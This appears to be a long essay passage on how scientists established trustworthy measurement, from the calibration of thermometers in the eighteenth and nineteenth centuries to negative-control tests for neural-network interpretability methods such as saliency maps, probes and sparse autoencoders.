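| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them to. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. These readings fit equally well with mercury expanding evenly and alcohol expanding faster as it gets warmer, or with alcohol expanding evenly and mercury expanding more slowly as it gets warmer.

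A theory of how liquids expand would settle the matter, but Chang points out on The HPS Podcast that this creates a second circle, since nobody could establish such a theory without a thermometer they already trusted. The physicist Ernst Mach avoided both circles because he thought that no fluid expands more evenly than another until people choose one as the standard, as Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*. The problem is serious only for someone who thinks that temperature is a real property, so that at most one of the readings 50, 44 and 26 can be right.

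This circle is like the one Collins described, but thermometer makers had an advantage over Weber and his critics. Nobody doubted that some things are hotter than others, and people could feel large differences by touch.

### Fixed points

To mark a scale, a thermometer maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman used his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Between about 1600 and 1771, people proposed fixed points including the first night frost, melting butter, blood heat, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

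Some of these are plainly not fixed, and experimenters could show this without a thermometer. They used a simpler device, the thermoscope, which is a tube of liquid with no numbers on it. A thermoscope can show whether the liquid returns to the same level every time someone puts the tube in melting ice, but not how much hotter one thing is than another.

People first trusted thermoscopes because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later, they trusted thermoscopes over their own sensations when the two disagreed. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to a hand that has just been in cold water, but a thermoscope gives a single reading for it. Chang calls the general rule the principle of respect: a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to inherit its authority, but may contradict it in particular cases.

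The philosopher Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that even the best eighteenth-century thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their readings for boiling water. In 1776 the Royal Society in London set up a committee under the chemist Henry Cavendish to study the problem. Air pressure caused some of the variation because it changes the boiling point, so the committee adopted a standard pressure.

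The temperature of boiling water also depended on how it boiled. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan naturalist who served on the committee, found that water grew more than a degree hotter between the first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected that dissolved air was making it bubble too early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Later experimenters found that the container affected the boiling point too. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured a boiling point of 101.232°C in a glass vessel and 100.000°C in a metal one. Adding iron filings to the glass vessel lowered its boiling point to 100.000°C.

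If the committee had insisted on pure water boiling in a perfectly clean vessel, it would have had no fixed point. Cavendish recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam above the water instead. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that this worked. When his water boiled at over 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Around 1880 John Aitken discovered that the steam point was not strictly fixed either. In air without dust, steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water. The steam point had seemed reliable because earlier experimenters used ordinary, unfiltered air, which contains dust.

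Chang concludes that experimenters have to manufacture fixed points when nature does not supply them. According to the NYU notes, he found that they removed causes of variation where they could, corrected for causes they could measure, and ignored small unexplained variations in the hope that these would go away. Ignoring the remaining variations was reasonable here because they were far smaller than the differences people wanted to measure, though it would not satisfy a determined sceptic.

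### De Luc's mixtures

Fixed points settle only the two ends of the scale. To find out which liquid was right in between, De Luc needed temperatures he could know without a thermometer. In 1772 he published results from a method that seemed to provide them, mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees, mixed in a container that loses no heat, should end up at 50. Other proportions give other known temperatures, and the best thermometer is the one whose readings come closest to them.

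De Luc used a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. In a mixture he calculated to be at 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, one with olive oil 37.8, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. The mercury reading was closest to 40, and De Luc declared that nature "gave us this mineral" for making thermometers.

His calculation assumed that water has a constant specific heat, meaning that warming it by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. Suppose instead that each degree above 50°C takes ten per cent more heat than each degree below it. Warming a litre of water from 0 to 100 then takes 50 units of heat for the first 50 degrees and 55 for the rest, or 105 in all. When this litre mixes with a litre at 0, each ends up with 52.5 units. The mixture is then at about 52.3 degrees, so a thermometer that read 50 would be wrong.

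Chemists had theoretical reasons to doubt that specific heat was constant, but they disagreed about the direction of the error. John Dalton argued that hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix, that this lowers their capacity for heat, and that mixtures must therefore be hotter than De Luc calculated. René-Just Haüy argued that at lower temperatures more of the heat goes into loosening the attraction between molecules, so mixtures must be cooler. Deciding between them required measuring how many degrees a known amount of heat adds to water at different temperatures, which takes a thermometer. De Luc had therefore only moved the problem from mercury to water.

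Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to find the right thermometer by theory alone. Like many of his contemporaries he thought heat was a fluid, called caloric. In 1821 he argued that a gas of density ρ, whose molecules each hold an amount *c* of free caloric, has pressure *P* = K₁ρ²*c*² and temperature *T* = K₂ρ*c*², where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing one equation by the other gives

*P* = (K₁/K₂)ρ*T*.

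At constant pressure, density must therefore fall in proportion as temperature rises, and volume must grow in the same proportion. The volume of the gas is then an exact measure of temperature, so the air thermometer is correct. Physicists still use this relation for an ideal gas, though they no longer believe in caloric. But nobody at the time could measure *c*, so only someone who already accepted Laplace's account of caloric had reason to accept his thermometer.

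### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to show which thermometer was right and looked for ones that were certainly wrong. He tested them for comparability, which requires thermometers of the same type to agree with each other in the same situation. If two mercury thermometers give different temperatures for the same bath, mercury thermometers cannot all be correct, whatever the bath's true temperature is.

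He tested mercury in several kinds of glass. The bulb expands as well as the mercury, so the height of the column depends on both. Each maker had set the instrument to read correctly at 0 and 100, but above 100 the readings diverged. The table shows how many degrees each mercury thermometer read above (+) or below (−) an air thermometer in the same bath.

| Air thermometer | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
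|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | no figure | no figure |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | no figure | no figure |

When the air thermometer read 350, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.50 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.00. The 6.5-degree difference between the two mercury readings counts against mercury. Their disagreement with the air thermometer does not matter for this test, because the air thermometer might itself have been wrong.

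Regnault ran a comparable test on air thermometers, checking whether instruments filled with different amounts of air agreed. These instruments keep air at a fixed volume and measure its pressure, which rises with temperature. He filled one to a pressure of 762.75 millimetres of mercury at 0°C and another to 583.07, so the second held about a quarter less air. In the same baths, the two agreed exactly at 95.57°C, and the largest gap he recorded was 0.29°C, at about 340°C. He concluded that the air thermometer was the only instrument anyone could use with confidence above 100°C.

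The test assumes that a real property has no more than one definite value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Logic does not prove this principle, and no experiment could, because an experimenter who found two values would conclude that she had made a mistake or was measuring more than one property. Chang regards the principle as part of what people mean by a real property, though he allows that such principles may turn out to be false.

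Regnault's results were convincing because he needed to assume very little else. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, since a failed prediction may be due to any of the other assumptions behind it. When a thermometer read 38.6 in De Luc's mixture instead of 40, the fault could lie with the mercury or with De Luc's belief about the specific heat of water. But when two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees in the same bath in Regnault's test, a defender of mercury had almost nothing else to blame. The philosopher Mariam Thalos argues that certifying a quantity by measurement comes, in an important sense, before theorising about it, and Regnault's work is a good example.

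A type of thermometer can pass the test and still be wrong. Water thermometers from one careful workshop might agree perfectly with each other and all read 26 in a bath at 50. Several types might also each pass while disagreeing with one another, and comparability would then give no reason to choose between them. Regnault came close to this difficulty when he found that the readings of air and sulphuric acid gas thermometers differed by nearly 3 degrees at about 320. Air had passed the test, but he could no longer assume, as Gay-Lussac and Dalton had in 1802, that all gases expand alike.

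Regnault could have kept varying the design indefinitely. He stopped when the agreement was good enough for the work he wanted to do, a decision Granados Mateo describes as trained judgement. Tal takes the episode as evidence against Mach, because Regnault chose air based on detailed experiments about which instruments gave reproducible results, not only for convenience.

### Mercury inside the air thermometer

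Regnault's air thermometer relied on mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited. A thin tube connected the bulb to the pressure gauge, and the air in the tube was not at the temperature of the bath. He used mercury thermometers to measure the tube's temperature so that he could correct for the difference.

Chang argues that this was legitimate because those readings had very little effect on the final temperature. The tube held only a small amount of air and stayed at fairly low temperatures, where mercury thermometers agree well with each other and with air thermometers. As a rough calculation, if the bulb is at 330°C and the tube is at room temperature with a hundredth of the bulb's volume, a one-degree error in the tube's mercury thermometer changes the final temperature by about 0.04 degrees. This is well below the differences Regnault was looking for.

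Regnault also did not have to defend every step behind a reading. If the mercury thermometers had introduced serious errors that varied from one instrument to another, the air thermometers' final readings would have disagreed, and they did not. This agreement could not reveal errors that affected all the air thermometers equally, but the calculation above gives a separate reason to think those were small.

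### Thomson's absolute temperature

Regnault had chosen air because it behaved consistently, but this still tied temperature to one substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that did not depend on any substance, and he found one in the theory of heat engines, which produce work as heat passes from a hot place to a cold one. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the efficiency of a perfectly reversible engine, one with no friction and no wasted heat, depends only on the temperatures of the two places.

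In 1848 Thomson proposed making every degree worth the same amount of work from a unit of heat. He changed the definition after James Joule persuaded him that an engine converts some of the heat into work, so that less comes out than goes in. From 1854 the ratio of two absolute temperatures was the ratio of the heat the engine takes in to the heat it gives out:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

If an engine takes in 400 units of heat at the hot end and gives out 300 at the cold end, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3.

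No one can build a perfectly reversible engine, but Thomson could show that an ideal-gas thermometer would agree with his scale, provided that all the heat the gas absorbs while expanding at constant temperature turns into work. Real gases are not quite ideal, so he and Joule measured the difference by forcing gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but most real gases cool slightly, and the amount of cooling shows how far a gas departs from the ideal. According to the NYU notes, they calculated that an air thermometer was very nearly right, reading about 0.03 degrees too high at 20 degrees on the absolute scale (counting from melting ice) and about 0.41 too low at 300.

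But Joule and Thomson needed thermometers to measure the cooling, so they were using readings from ordinary thermometers to correct ordinary thermometers. This looks like the same circularity.

A method associated with Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier makes it clear why this can work. For a real gas, pressure and volume follow

*pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*,

where *R* is a constant and φ is a small number that measures the departure from an ideal gas. The Joule–Thomson experiments gave, for air,

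φ = 0.001173 × (*p*/*p*₀) × (*T*₀/*T*)³,

where *p*₀ is standard pressure and *T*₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. Calculating φ takes a value for *T*, which is the thing the experimenter is trying to find. So she begins by using the air thermometer's reading as if it were *T*. She calculates φ, puts it into the gas law, and gets a corrected value of *T*. She can then use the corrected value to calculate φ again.

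At 300°C and standard pressure, the air thermometer's error of 0.41 degrees is about 0.07 per cent of the absolute temperature. Since φ depends on the cube of *T*, φ will be wrong by about 0.2 per cent. But φ is only about 0.00013 at this temperature, so this error changes *T* by less than 0.0002 degrees. One round of correction has reduced the error by a factor of more than 2,000. The constant 0.001173 also came from experiments with imperfect thermometers, but even if it were wrong by one per cent, the corrected temperature would change by less than a thousandth of a degree.

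The method succeeds because the old thermometer's errors affect the result only through a small correction. If air had behaved very differently from an ideal gas, using an air thermometer's readings to correct that same thermometer might have failed. Joule and Thomson stopped after one round of correction. Chang adds that, in principle, experimenters should continue, checking that the corrections keep getting smaller for each gas and that thermometers containing different gases approach the same scale.

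Gas thermometers became the international standard. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025) recounts that the first international temperature scale, adopted in 1889, used hydrogen at constant volume. It also notes that specialists still correct gas thermometers for the differences between real and ideal gases.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard until what they learn with it lets them correct it. The standard for temperature went from bodily sensation to thermoscopes, then to thermometers with numbers, Regnault's air thermometer, and Thomson's absolute scale, and no stage had a foundation that was beyond doubt.

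Chang judges progress by enrichment and self-correction, since he does not measure it by closeness to the truth. Enrichment means that a new standard keeps what the old one could do and adds to it. Thermometers kept the thermoscope's ability to show which of two things is hotter, and added numbers that people in different cities could compare. Self-correction happens when an inquiry changes the standard it began with, as when thermoscopes showed that touch is an unreliable guide to temperature. Chang compares this to someone who can see the scratches on their glasses only by wearing the glasses in front of a mirror.

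The term comes from mathematics, where iteration means repeating a procedure to improve an initial guess. Chang admits the comparison is loose. Correcting gas thermometers does involve repeating a procedure, but no rule led from the thermoscope to the thermometer, and he says philosophers have yet to explain how people find the next step. He also accepts that iteration can reach a dead end. His example is alchemy, which produced useful discoveries but never achieved its aim of making gold.

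### Frozen mercury and Wedgwood's clay

A thermometer that works in one temperature range can fail outside it without any obvious sign. In Siberia in the 1730s, Johann Gmelin recorded temperatures as low as −120°F with a mercury thermometer, which he trusted more than his senses. But mercury freezes at about −40°F, so the mercury in his thermometer had solidified and no longer gave valid readings.

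Later experimenters found the freezing point of mercury by comparing instruments that worked in different ways. In 1837 Claude Pouillet checked a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated junction of two metals, against an air thermometer. The thermocouple gave a freezing point of −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers all read within half a degree of that. Pouillet could not prove that any of these instruments was accurate so far below zero, but there was no obvious reason why instruments based on air, alcohol and electric current would all be wrong by the same amount.

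Very high temperatures were harder to measure, because mercury boils at 357°C and glass softens. The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to know how hot his kilns were. In 1782 he announced a pyrometer, a thermometer for high temperatures, which relied on clay shrinking when fired. He put a small piece of clay in the kiln, measured how much it had shrunk, and converted the shrinkage into degrees on his own scale.

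Wedgwood used a piece of silver to connect his degrees with Fahrenheit's, because it worked in both ranges. He compared its expansion with a mercury thermometer at lower temperatures and with his clay at higher ones. He concluded that one Wedgwood degree equals 130 Fahrenheit degrees and that zero on his scale is about 1,077°F. The NYU notes list his figures beside current ones.

| Melting point of | Wedgwood degrees | Converted to °F | Current value, °F |
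|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | about 1,763 |
| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | about 1,984 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | about 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | about 2,100 to 2,190 |

No single conversion factor could have corrected Wedgwood's scale, because the clay did not shrink evenly. Matching the modern melting point of gold would require each Wedgwood degree to equal about 27 Fahrenheit degrees, but matching that of cast iron would require about 8. Wedgwood could not have detected the uneven shrinkage with a silver bar, which melts at the bottom of the range. His scale also puts copper's melting point below silver's. He could have found that mistake without any numbers, by heating both metals slowly in one furnace and seeing which melted first.

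Wedgwood's critics did not have the modern values, but they had other methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum, the pressure of hot air, the time a hot object took to cool, or the amount of ice it melted. Each method relied on an untested assumption, for instance that platinum expands evenly or that an object's specific heat is the same when it is red-hot. Their estimates of gold's melting point ran from about 1,300 to 2,590°F. Chang thinks each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was agreeing much better with one another than with his.

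Chang suggests two requirements for extending a scale. Conformity means that the new standard must fit what people already understand about the quantity in the new range, such as which of two things is hotter. Overlap means that the old and new standards must give consistent results where both work. Wedgwood's clay overlapped with mercury only through the silver, and Chang compares the result to a bridge made of "three twisted planks".

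The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. He would have said that shrinking clay and expanding mercury measure two different quantities, so Wedgwood was not extending the mercury scale. Chang replies that Wedgwood wanted to connect the two scales because he and everyone else already thought that furnaces had temperatures. That shared idea gave his critics a reason to object when the numbers came out wrong.

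### Coherence, truth and error

Agreement among other methods discredited Wedgwood's pyrometer, but agreement can also mislead. If every workshop in the 1840s had used Choisy-le-Roi crystal, all mercury thermometers might have passed Regnault's test while reading about ten degrees too high at 350 degrees. Regnault found the fault because he varied the glass. A test of agreement can expose an error only if the experimenter changes whatever is causing it, and she may not know what that is. A process that relies on agreement can therefore converge on an error, most likely when all the instruments have the same defect.

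Many philosophers of measurement accept this and conclude that coherence is all we can have. Chang himself has written that truth, in the sense of correspondence to reality, is beyond our reach. He thinks absolute temperature had no definite values until experimenters connected Thomson's abstract definition to real instruments, so nobody was getting closer to values that already existed. On The HPS Podcast he makes the more modest claim that convergence gives people something stable to build on, which is worth having even if it is not the best position available.

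Bas van Fraassen holds that the questions of what temperature is and what counts as measuring it cannot be answered separately. We can now use modern physics to explain why air thermometers worked, but people in the 1840s had to judge them using the theories and instruments they had. As Tal explains, van Fraassen thinks the circular dependence between the two questions seems vicious only to someone who demands a starting point free of assumptions. Comparing a thermometer with temperature itself would require a view of nature from outside all theories and instruments, which van Fraassen thinks is impossible.

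Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts this history but draws a different conclusion. He defends fixed point realism, the view that successful measurements give people knowledge of stable points in the world and the distances between them, even if every theory about those points turns out to be wrong. Physicists have replaced caloric with energy, but the boiling point of water is still the same distance from the freezing points of water and oxygen.

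Isaac argues from convergence and from precision. Measurements converge when methods that rely on different theories give the same number. His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random movement of particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the charge on oil drops, where the same random movement was only a source of noise. Others used the radiation from hot bodies or the blue of the sky. None of these methods assumed a value for the constant, but they all assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not claim that their agreement proves it.

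Isaac's argument from precision depends on people being unable to change the distances between numbers. Biologists who find an animal that does not fit their categories can redraw the categories, but an experimenter who gets 360.5 from one thermometer and 354 from another cannot redefine the difference away. She can reduce it only by finding a setup that brings the readings closer together, and she will not find one unless what she is measuring is stable.

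Failed attempts to measure absolute zero support Isaac here. Before Thomson, William Irvine's version of the caloric theory implied that chemists could calculate absolute zero from specific and latent heats. Irvine got −900°F from water and ice. Dalton's results ranged from −4,000 to −11,000°F, and Lavoisier and Laplace's from −600 to −14,000°C. Irvine's supporters could not make these numbers agree by changing a definition.

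Tal's study of atomic clocks is the hardest case for Isaac. Coordinated Universal Time is a weighted average of many clocks, and a clock gets more weight if it has agreed well with the average in the past. In Isaac's account, Tal concludes that the stability of this average gives knowledge of how instruments behave, and that it is a mistake to try to separate what people contribute to the stability from what nature does. Isaac replies that no choice of weights could make unsteady clocks agree so precisely, and that the clocks remain tied to caesium atoms, which physicists have studied in many independent ways.

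Isaac is right that agreement on this scale could not come from human choices alone, but he goes too far in calling the evidence from successful measurement incontrovertible. Precise readings may all contain the same error, as those from the crystal thermometers did, and convergence rules this out only to the extent that the methods are independent. Thermometers give good grounds for realism because air, alcohol, electric currents and the theory of engines have so little in common. A scale based on several versions of one instrument would give much weaker grounds, even if its readings were just as precise.

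His argument also applies only to measurements that place things a definite distance apart. He explicitly excludes procedures that sort things into categories or rank them. Sorting lacks the protection that numbers give, because people can often restore agreement by changing what a category includes.

Outside physics, it may be unclear whether there is a single value to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how psychologists test a questionnaire by checking whether it agrees with other procedures meant to measure the same attribute. The psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks this agreement is not enough, because a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Joel Michell objects that psychologists have not seriously tested whether attributes such as intelligence are quantities. Tal doubts that repeated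 correction can improve well-being questionnaires the way it improved thermometers, because deciding what should count as well-being is partly an ethical question.

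## Tests on networks that should contain nothing to find

A negative control is a test in which a sound method should find nothing. Weber ran one by shifting one detector's record against the other's, and Levine and Garwin ran another by connecting their recorder to a signal generator instead of the bar. They only had to be sure that no gravitational wave could have produced what they counted, so they didn't need a detector they already trusted.

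Interpretability researchers can do the same with a network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are random. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that is supposed to reveal what networks learn should give clearly different results on it than on a trained network. Researchers need only assume that the right answer for the random network is "nothing". They do not need to know the right answer for the trained network, which they lacked in the case of the deception feature.

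### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are the heat maps that attribution methods draw over an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using any network. The bird's outline in a saliency map may therefore come from the photograph alone, even if it seems to explain why a network answered "bird".

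The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps from before and after. It usually replaced the weights in stages, from the layer nearest the output down to the layer nearest the image. The networks included the large image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

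| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the pixel | Large change |
| GradCAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer | Large change |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost none |
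| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Signs scrambled, picture still recognisable |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up over scaled versions of the image | Signs scrambled, picture still recognisable |

The picture survives in gradient × input because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. The background of a handwritten digit consists of zeros, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are, and even a random network produces a map in the shape of the digit. With Inception v3, a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Someone who only looked at the picture would have missed that the map's ranking of pixels by signed value had lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

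In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it classified more than 95 per cent of the training images correctly. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In their medical comparison, an explanation of a CT scan that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

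They concluded only that every method ignores some changes to the network or the data, and that researchers should reject a method for a task if any change it ignores matters to that task. Debugging a network, for instance, requires a map that depends on the weights.

A method that gave every pixel a new random score for each network would pass the test, so a pass doesn't show that an explanation is reliable. Yet *SUNY* (2023), which introduces another saliency method, describes the test as a way to validate whether an explanation is reliable. It reports a pass because the maps for an example image changed as the weights became random.

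### Random labels for probes

Probes raise a different worry, because a probe is itself trained and may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

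Hewitt and Liang measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning by training it on a control task with random labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to construct this task for a probe that identifies parts of speech. The researcher assigns a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary, then relabels the whole text accordingly, so "walk" might be an adverb wherever it appears. Grammatical information in the activations cannot help the probe predict these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

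Suppose a test text has 100 words and five parts of speech. Eighty of the words appeared in the training text with only one part of speech, ten appeared with two, and ten are new. One probe has memorised a label for each word. On the real task it gets the 80 right, half of the ambiguous words, and a fifth of the new ones by guessing, for a total of 87. On the control task no word is ambiguous, so it gets all 90 familiar words right and guesses two of the new ones correctly, for a total of 92. A second probe cannot memorise words but predicts parts of speech well from the activations.

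| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising probe | 87 | 92 | −5 |
| Reading probe | 95 | 20 | 75 |

The two probes differ by only eight points in accuracy but by 80 in selectivity. Real probes fall between them. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were more selective at part-of-speech tagging than probes with several layers and similar accuracy.

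A control task rules out only the shortcut it tests for, so researchers may need more than one. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers insert it into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

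The measure there is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing would score 0.5. All 50 probes had positive selectivity against the second control, averaging 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position alone does not explain the probes' performance.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is reasonable if it means only that the probe did not memorise its answers. High selectivity doesn't show that the network learned the property in training or that the network uses it.

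### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network test to sparse autoencoders. They used language models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each:

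- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a model with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment at the input;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a word appeared.

For each autoencoder, they picked 100 features at random. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. The model then used that description to judge whether the words marked in other examples were the ones on which the feature was active. If it judged correctly, the feature counted as interpretable.

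In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the version that received noise scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite Bricken and others, who had found that these scores separated trained from random single-layer models. The test therefore seems to lose its ability to tell the two apart as models grow, and researchers most want to use it on large models.

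The features themselves differed between random and trained models. Those from random models mostly responded to one word or fragment. One feature in an untrained model responded to "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. Another responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, and its automatic description began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions.

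Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if a feature is active on only one word and grows as its activity spreads over more. Entropy separated the trained models from the random ones, which the description scores had not done. High entropy does not show that a feature is meaningful, since the version that received noise had high entropy throughout and its features could not be described. But the separation suggests that the autoencoders were picking up something different in trained models that the usual score did not detect.

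### Random directions in a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and disabled part of the method instead. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is for a given input, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. The researchers trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted kinds. The first kept its random starting directions throughout training. The second could turn each direction only slightly. The third had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature.

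The table gives average scores over three runs for one design of autoencoder, with 73,728 features, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
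| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The fully trained version scored 0.90 on automatic descriptions, and the one with nearly fixed directions scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders, because they compare the trained version with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reproduced variance, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing facts. The gaps are still small for a method meant to find the right directions.

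The baseline with nearly fixed directions can also learn a good deal, so it is less random than it sounds. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of coming equally close to any particular true feature. But since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with something it learns, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the requirement to 0.95, which limits the learned similarity to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for detecting concepts fell from 0.66 to 0.64. The baseline's freedom to learn therefore explains only some of its success.

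The editing test could hardly distinguish a good autoencoder from no edit at all in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B. A successful edit changes the model's answer about where Paris is to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the second, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. In both settings, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so a tie there is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders.

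The scores for detecting concepts are more damaging. With directions frozen at their random starting values, the best single feature did almost as well as one from a trained autoencoder. Among more than 70,000 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and the test selects those few. Levine had obtained a signal from random numbers in much the same way. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder also train these baselines and report the difference in scores on each test.

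### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of five per cent, about 50 in every 1,000 places will appear to respond by chance.

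In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They list reports of attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches that produced plausible explanations of random networks. They also ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

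Their remedy is to run the method on many random networks and treat the comparison as a statistical test. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A trained network can therefore pass the usual five per cent threshold only by beating all 20. If one random network does as well, p rises to about 0.095.

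Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. The researchers also randomised a small Pythia model, keeping only its trained embeddings. Probes for the location of named places did significantly better in the final layers of the trained model than in the randomised version.

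The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, a single one that happens to score well is enough to prevent a significant result, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. A probe can also pick up sentiment from random networks, because their activations still differ from word to word and it can learn that "terrible" indicates negative sentiment.

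The choice of random network also matters. Méloux and colleagues suggest several alternatives to random weights, including shuffled labels and a random rotation of the activations. A rotation would be useless for testing an ordinary linear probe. A new probe trained on the rotated activations can score exactly as before, because training can find weights that are rotated to match, so no finding could ever pass the test. A good control has to destroy what the researcher claims to have found and leave everything else unchanged, so the researcher needs some idea of what else has to be preserved.

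Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a very low bar. They propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state in advance which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the lowest average error,

L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*).

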